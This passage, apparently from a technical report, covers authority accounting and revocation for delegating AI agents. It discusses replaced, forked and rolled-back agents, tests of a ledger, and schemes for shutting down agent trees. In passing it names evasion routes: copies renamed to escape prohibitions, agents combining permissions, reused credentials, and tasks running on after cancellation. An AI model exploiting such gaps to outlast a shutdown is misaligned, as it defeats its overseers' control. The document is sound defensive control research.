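amount spent + amounts remaining with all active generations ≤ original grant,

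which here is 25 + 45 + 30 = 100. The original stops when its copies start. If it is to keep working beside a copy, it has to continue as one of the new generations.

A similar problem arises when copies combine permissions that are harmless separately. One copy might keep the right to read customer data and the other the right to send files outside the company. Together they could send customer data outside, although nobody authorized that. Zhu and Wang therefore define a permission by the whole action, including the data, the destination and the purpose. Cooperating copies may take an action only if one of them holds the permission for all of it.

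The same accounting covers the other ways in which an agent can change:

| Change | The old generation | Authority of the new generation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | stops as the new one starts | at most what the old one had left |
| Fork into copies | stops as the copies start | at most what the old one had left, divided among them |
| Rollback to earlier code | stops as the restored one starts | at most what the old one had left |
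| New root | every generation must already have stopped | a new grant from an outside authority |

When an agent is replaced, the ledger first reserves the old generation's remaining authority. While that authority is reserved, the old generation cannot start new actions. A single transaction then stops the old generation and starts its successor, because a crash between separate steps could leave both generations active, or neither. Someone outside the agent's control must also approve the successor, so an agent cannot certify its own new version.

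Rolling back an agent's code does not restore authority it has already spent. Suppose an agent had a budget of 100 units, spent 90 and then began to behave badly after an update. If the operator restores the code from before the update, the restored agent receives a new number and at most the remaining 10 units, because the other 90 are already spent. Rewinding in *L3M* has a similar limit. It restores files that an agent changed but cannot take back a web request that has already left the machine.

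The restored generation counts as a child of the faulty generation it replaced, so it carries the faulty generation's marker. If the operator only rolls back, the faulty generation stops and the restored one can work. Banning the marker before the rollback makes rollback impossible, and banning it afterwards stops the restored generation too. An operator who uses the ban, the stronger measure, in an emergency can therefore return to the old code only under a new root.

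A new root needs a new grant from an authority that the agent doesn't control, and it can begin only once no generation in the population is active. Its first generation carries none of the old markers. This lets a repaired agent return to service after a ban, but it would also let D return unrepaired if the outside authority failed to recognize it. The old bans stay in force, as does any limit on what the whole population may hold at once. But spending restarts from zero, so a population limited to 100 units could spend 100 under one root and another 100 under the next.

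### Tests of replaced and copied agents

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 32 cases. Twenty-four make a harmless or harmful change to one of six parts of an agent, such as its code, memory rules or language model. The other eight include copied budgets, a banned ancestor, an attempt to reuse old authority through a rollback, and an old generation that acts after being replaced. The full method decided all 32 cases correctly, allowing 14 and denying 18.

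The researchers also scored four simpler rules:

| Rule | Cases right out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Allow any agent whose session is still valid | 14 |
| Deny any agent that has changed at all | 18 |
| Cascade along revoked delegations | 23 |
| Check each new generation against its parent's limit | 29 |

The researchers scored each rule by applying its logic, not by running other people's systems. The cascade's nine errors make it look worse at revocation than it is. Six appear to be cases where a change weakened the agent's own controls, which no rule about delegations would detect. The other three concern copied budgets, an overlap between old and new generations, and rollback. The parent-limit rule made only three errors, one of them on the copied budget. Since the researchers chose the cases to show differences between the rules, the scores don't indicate how often each rule would fail in practice.

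They also killed the program at 16 points while it was saving a replacement. After each restart, the ledger held either the complete old state or the complete new one, never two active generations. When two successors competed, exactly one of them succeeded in each of the 32 orderings tested.

Two further tests used public software for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, the researchers produced one changed descendant, restarted it as a separate process and transferred authority to it. The descendant could then act, and the ledger blocked its predecessor. But the researchers wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's change themselves and did not run its full evolution process, so the method has not yet been tested on a population of agents that keeps changing on its own.

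The tested version is also narrower than the general model. It lets only one active generation hold each kind of permission, so two copies could not both make payments, even from separate budgets. It also does not verify who sends it commands. Even the general model gives each generation a single parent, so it cannot combine two agents into one that keeps the authority of both.

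## Choosing a combination for shutting down a tree of agents

Suppose a human, H, owns a resource and authorizes two AI agents, A and B. A authorizes A1 and A2 to do parts of its work, and A1 authorizes A11. Every grant includes the right to pass access on. H may later want to stop A11 alone, A's whole branch, or all five agents, and no single revocation scheme is best for all three.

### How each choice affects the tree

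If H revokes A's right locally, only A stops. H becomes the grantor of A1 and A2, and A11 keeps its grant from A1. All three keep working under H's authority, although H may not know they exist. Stopping the whole branch this way takes a separate revocation for each of the four agents, and an agent whose right H has not yet revoked can authorize new ones. A global revocation stops all four at once and leaves B running.

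A local revocation can also cancel an earlier prohibition. Suppose A had prohibited A11 from having access. Under the good-chain rule, A's prohibition counts only in chains that contain A. When H removes A and takes over as A1's grantor, A11's chain becomes H, A1, A11, and A11 regains access. To prevent this, H would have to repeat A's prohibition.

If only A11 misbehaves, grant-dependent rules let only A1 revoke it directly, and A1 may be busy, faulty or misled by the same bad input. H can get around this, as the police director John could, by locally revoking A and then A1, which makes H the grantor of A11. H can then revoke A11, but this takes three revocations in total, and H must afterward restore A and A1, which did nothing wrong. Under a grant-independent rule, H needs only one revocation.

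If H uses a prohibition for this, it has to be a strong one, because a weak prohibition disables only the grants its issuer made, and H made none to A11. H could instead delete A1's grant to A11, but A1 could immediately make it again.

Dominance also matters if an agent has a second grantor. Suppose B had also authorized A. After a weak deletion by H, A would still have authority through the chain H, B, A, and its whole branch would continue to work. A strong deletion would remove B's grant to A as well.

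Resilience determines whether B can restore the branch afterwards. In the table, H acts on the original tree, and B later authorizes either A or A1.

| H's action | Agents with access | If B then authorizes A | If B authorizes A1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local delete of A's right | B, A1, A2, A11 | all five | B, A1, A2, A11 |
| Global delete of A's right | B | B, A | B, A1 |
| Weak global negative against A | B | all five | B, A1, A11 |
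| Strong global negative against A | B | B | B, A1, A11 |
| Strong global negative against each of A, A1, A2 and A11 | B | B | B |

The weak negative is worse than a global deletion here because the branch's old grants stay in the record, and a single grant from B to A revives them all. After a deletion, A would have to authorize its helpers again.

Even a strong negative against A applies only to A, so B can still authorize A1. A1's old grant to A11 then takes effect again.

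### Stopping the whole tree

To stop every agent, H only has to delete its own grants to A and B, and the weak global delete is enough. Every rooted chain begins with a grant from H, so without those grants no chain exists, however many grants the agents have made to each other. No agent then has access or the authority to restore it.

Dominance and resilience therefore make no difference, because there is no other grantor for H to override and no new grant can take effect until H makes one. Propagation still matters, because two local deletions would make H the grantor of A1 and A2.

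The argument assumes that H deletes every grant it has made. If H authorized a third agent, C, last month and has forgotten doing so, C can reauthorize A and B the same day. Using a single command to delete all of H's grants is safer than deleting them from a list H compiles in a hurry.

The system must also work out the deletions together, or it may miss an agent that both A and B authorize. *VERA* notes that this situation arises when an operator shuts down a whole workflow or responds to a stolen key. In the graphs it extracted from other developers' applications, 8 of 33 pairs of alternative parents had this problem.

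H does not have to delete both grants at the same time. If H deletes A's grant first, B could authorize A again, but that new grant loses its support when H deletes B's grant.

### Stopping one branch while the other runs

If B keeps running, it can still delegate. It might restore A without any bad intent, for example because its task needs a helper and A is on the list of available agents.

If B needs no helpers, H can give it a plain grant when launching it. Only H can then authorize A's branch after a global deletion, so the deletion lasts as long as a prohibition would. H could instead let B delegate at first and later withdraw only that right, but any helpers B had already authorized would lose access.

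If B does need to delegate, H can prohibit every agent that stops as a result of removing A. With G for the delegation graph and G − A for the same graph without A, these agents are

reach(G) \ reach(G − A).

This is *VERA*'s rule, except that it removes an agent instead of a single delegation. In the original tree, the set contains A, A1, A2 and A11. If B had also authorized A2, A2 would keep its chain from H through B, so H would not prohibit it. The calculation takes two searches of the graph, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of agents and grants.

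Prohibiting everyone below A would be simpler, but it would also stop agents that other branches share. In *VERA*'s tests on random graphs, a full cascade wrongly stopped an average of about six agents in graphs of 100 agents and about 80 in denser graphs of 2,000. Real workflows may share agents more or less often than these graphs.

Sparing a shared agent is not always right, however. If A has been feeding false data to A2, A2 may pass it on to B. H can add A2 to the prohibited agents, but B then loses a helper. The delegation graph doesn't help H decide, because it records who authorized A2 but not what A told A2.

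### What a single source of authority simplifies

An ordinary strong revocation by H is the same as one that is strong over all grantors, because every chain starts with H, so every grantor depends on H. H needs no separate permission to override the others.

If A and B have both authorized A2, an ordinary strong revocation by A leaves B's grant in place, while one that is strong over all grantors removes it. The two have the same effect for everyone above the target only in a tree, where each agent has a single grantor.

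If only H issues prohibitions, deciding who has access also becomes easy. H comes first in every chain, so a chain is good exactly when it contains no agent that H has prohibited. The system can remove those agents from the graph and search for any path from H to the agent asking for access. This is fast however the agents are connected, whereas the general problem is NP-complete.

However, Cramer and colleagues let others issue prohibitions too, so they can react quickly. With AI agents the difference in speed could be large. A might notice within a second that A11 is deleting files, while H might not read A's message until morning.

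One way to keep both advantages is to reserve prohibitions for H and let agents delete any grant below them. A could then delete A1's grant to A11 and report it to H. If A1 made the grant again, A could withdraw A1's right too. The record would contain only grants and H's prohibitions, so a plain search would still be enough. But A1 could restore A11 before H acted, and A might have to give up A1 to prevent this.

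### The case for the strictest combination

A strong, global, negative and grant-independent revocation is useful to H because it does not require any agent's cooperation. H can act against A11 without A1's help, and B cannot keep A running through a second grant or authorize it again.

It also takes little work to carry out. If the system checks the whole chain at every request, one prohibition against A stops A1, A2 and A11 at their next request, even if H does not know they exist. This check is a stricter form of Zhang and colleagues' lazy enforcement.

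Grant independence should still come with limits on who may revoke whom. If the power to revoke runs only downward, H can act against every agent, A against the three below it, A1 against A11, and B against nobody. A fault in B then cannot shut down A's branch, and A11 cannot remove the agents that supervise it. Someone who hijacks A can use its power to revoke only to stop the three agents below it.

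The good-chain rule already ignores a prohibition unless its issuer comes before the target in the chain. A prohibition against A therefore has no effect if it comes from A11, which is later in the chain, or from B, which is not in A's chain. If every prohibition overrode every grant, the system would have to check separately whether each issuer came before its target.

The restriction is a drawback when the fault lies higher up the tree. A11 may be the first to see that A is sending data to the wrong place, but it cannot stop A. It can only report to H, and for that it needs a way to reach H that A does not control.

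### The case against it

H may be wrong about A. A single prohibition against A stops four agents, and B cannot correct the mistake while H is away, because the prohibition is meant to keep B from restoring A. A deletion would let B restore A, which is useful if A is safe but a weakness if A is dangerous.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework for AI agents that includes a "kill switch", which invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one. It also reports the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting may be impractical or could cause significant economic loss. If A stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, both databases may be unusable.

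H can reduce this harm by treating rights separately. Each right has its own delegation graph, so H could prohibit A from placing new orders and still let it cancel the ones it has placed. This works only if H separated the two rights beforehand. If A holds one general right to use the ordering system, H can only take away the whole right or leave it in place.

A strong global negative against A need not affect an agent that B has also authorized, as long as the system overrides other grantors' authorizations only for A. Shared agents are therefore a weaker objection than they may appear. A system for shutting down agents should not override as widely as the 2014 rules of Cramer and colleagues do, and should let H name any further targets.

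Prohibitions also make it easier to restore the branch after a mistake. If H lifts the prohibition against A, all four agents regain access. After a global deletion, H, A and A1 would have to make four new grants between them, and A would have to remember the limits it had set for each helper. If H has prohibited each of the four agents separately, the system can label the prohibitions with their common cause so that H can lift them together.

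The strictest combination seems right for an emergency when H has reason to distrust the branch and cannot tell how far the trouble extends. An agent stopped needlessly can usually resume, but H cannot recall data that an agent has already published. A milder scheme is enough for ordinary changes. If H is replacing A with a newer model, a local revocation lets A1 and A2 keep working. If A has finished its task, a weak global delete clears the branch without leaving a prohibition that H might later forget to lift.

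### Suspending everything and restoring selectively

If H knows only that something in the tree is going wrong, it can prohibit both A and B, look for the cause while nothing is running, and then restore the agents it trusts.

If the cause turns out to be A11, H should prohibit A11 before lifting the prohibitions against A and B, since the reverse order would let A11 act in between. Counting the two original prohibitions, this takes five steps. If H had known the cause from the start, one prohibition would have been enough, and the other four agents would not have been interrupted.

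H may want to restore B before the investigation ends because no evidence implicates B's branch. But if H has prohibited only A, B can then authorize A1 or A11. Before B resumes, H should also prohibit A1, A2 and A11, or restore B without the right to delegate.

H could also delete its two grants and rebuild the tree. To restore everyone except A11, H would have to authorize A and B again, and A would have to authorize A1 and A2. This is more work than lifting a suspension, but no agent regains authority unless someone decides that it should. Lifting a suspension restores every old grant that H has not blocked, including grants that H never saw. Rebuilding is therefore better if H doubts A's choice of helpers, and suspension is better if H expects to find a single fault.

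The record of grants needs some protection against changes during a suspension. Cramer and colleagues' 2016 definitions do not require a grantor to have access when it adds a grant. A could therefore record a grant to a new agent, X, while suspended, and X would gain access when H let A resume. The system should refuse grants from anyone who has no access at the time.

Their method for keeping a current list of who has access covers new grants and new prohibitions from the owner, but not the lifting of a prohibition. The simplest fix is to repeat the search from H whenever H lifts one.

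Under the good-chain rule, H could shut down the whole tree by issuing one prohibition against itself. The rule excludes any chain with a member who has prohibited itself, and H is a member of every chain. Every agent would lose access, including any that H had forgotten, and lifting the prohibition would restore access for all of them. H would lose its own access too, so a practical version would have to exempt H.

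Whether H should suspend everything depends mostly on what B is doing. An hour's pause does little harm if B is sorting old documents. But if B is answering emergency calls, H should stop only A's branch unless there is evidence against B.

### What current agent systems provide

Existing systems offer parts of this combination, and Zhou and Zhang describe several in their November 2026 survey. MiniScope gives agents permissions for a session. When a user revokes an authorization, MiniScope invalidates the session tokens that depend on it, which resembles a global deletion in the classification. SAGA, a security architecture for agents, checks whether a token is still valid and limits the number of requests.

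These mechanisms withdraw existing tokens, and the survey describes none that prevents an agent from receiving a new one. If H revoked A's token in such a system and B could obtain another for A, H would need a separate prohibition.

The shape of the tree also matters. *VERA* discusses the Agent Passport System, a proposed standard in which every agent has exactly one parent and a revocation removes the whole branch below its target. This fits H's original tree, but not one in which A and B share an agent. In more general tools, revocation often stops at an organizational boundary. In Kubernetes, which manages programs on groups of servers, deleting a binding between a user and a role affects only one section of the system. If A1 ran at another company, H's revocation might not reach it.

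Zhou and Zhang suggest that revocation rules for requests a service has already received should depend on what that service can do. Some services can cancel a request, others can only report whether it was completed, and some can do neither.

### Three assumptions

The whole-tree argument and both simplifications assume that H is the only source of authority. If another company, Y, can authorize agents to use the same resource and has authorized A2, A2 keeps its access after H deletes every grant. A2 could also authorize A again under Y's authority. H's strong revocations would no longer override everyone, because A2 would have a chain that does not contain H. H and Y would have to act together to stop the whole tree.

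Prohibitions also depend on agents keeping stable identities, since a copy of A under a new name could escape a prohibition against A. Deleting all of H's grants is less vulnerable to this, because a copy needs its own grant and nobody is left who could make one. A copy that inherited an uncancelled credential would still have access, so the system must check the grant behind a credential as well as the credential itself.

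Finally, the program that enforces revocations and the record it relies on must be outside the agents' control, because AI models sometimes work around restrictions, as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes. Even agents that don't try to evade a shutdown can keep running if the only way to stop them is through the framework that runs them. Zhu and Wang cite experiments on agent frameworks in which tasks kept running after a cancellation or a timeout. These results led the experimenters to put the final check outside the software that runs the agents.

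Some products already separate the two. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in isolated environments, issues new credentials when an environment restarts and invalidates the old ones. Deleting the environment cuts off its supervising program, so a frozen agent cannot resume. NVIDIA's Sentry hardware design monitors agents from outside the machine's security domain, and the company states that it can isolate an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. H would still have to decide which agents to stop, and a monitor that reacts to attempted escapes would not detect A11 misusing a right that A1 had properly granted.
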